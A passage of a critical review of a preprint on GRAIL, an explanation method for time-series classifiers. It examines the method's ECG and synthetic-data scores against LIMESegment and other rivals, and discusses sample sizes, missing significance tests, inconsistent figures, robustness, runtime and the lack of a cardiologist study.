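The comparison used 100 heartbeats for ECG but only 20 to 30 series for each of the other datasets, and scores based on so few series can shift a great deal. In another experiment with the same default reference group, GRAIL scored 0.620 on Synth instead of 0.872. That is still far above its rivals' negative scores, but the difference between LIMESegment and integrated gradients is so small that shifts of this size could reverse it. When Menadjiev and colleagues explained 200 ECG heartbeats instead of 100, LIMESegment's score rose from 0.507 to 0.591, an increase more than seven times its gap to integrated gradients in the main table. They tested whether GRAIL's advantage over each rival was statistically significant, but reported no such test between the rivals.

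GRAIL's developers also chose the tests for their own method and had to write their own versions of two competitors, including GroupSegment-SHAP, because no code was available. The paper is a preprint and has some inconsistencies. For example, it gives the ECG score of a faster version of GRAIL as 0.556 in one place and 0.776 in another, apparently because two different versions have the same name.

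The paper provides little evidence on robustness. It reports how much GRAIL's scores change under small alterations to ECG data, with maximum sensitivities from 0.72 to 0.91 depending on the type of curve the generator draws. The same table gives no sensitivities for the eight rival methods it lists, so the results don't establish whether regional scores from GRAIL or LIMESegment are more robust than a gradient map.

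GRAIL is slow. It took about 12 seconds to explain one ECG heartbeat, compared with 0.5 seconds for LIMESegment and 0.02 seconds for TS-MULE. That may be acceptable for a doctor with a single difficult case, but not for a monitor that records a heartbeat every second.

Menadjiev and colleagues have not yet shown GRAIL's explanations to cardiologists and name a user study as their next step. Named waves are probably easier for a cardiologist to discuss than 288 separate scores for a heartbeat, but their experiments didn't test that.
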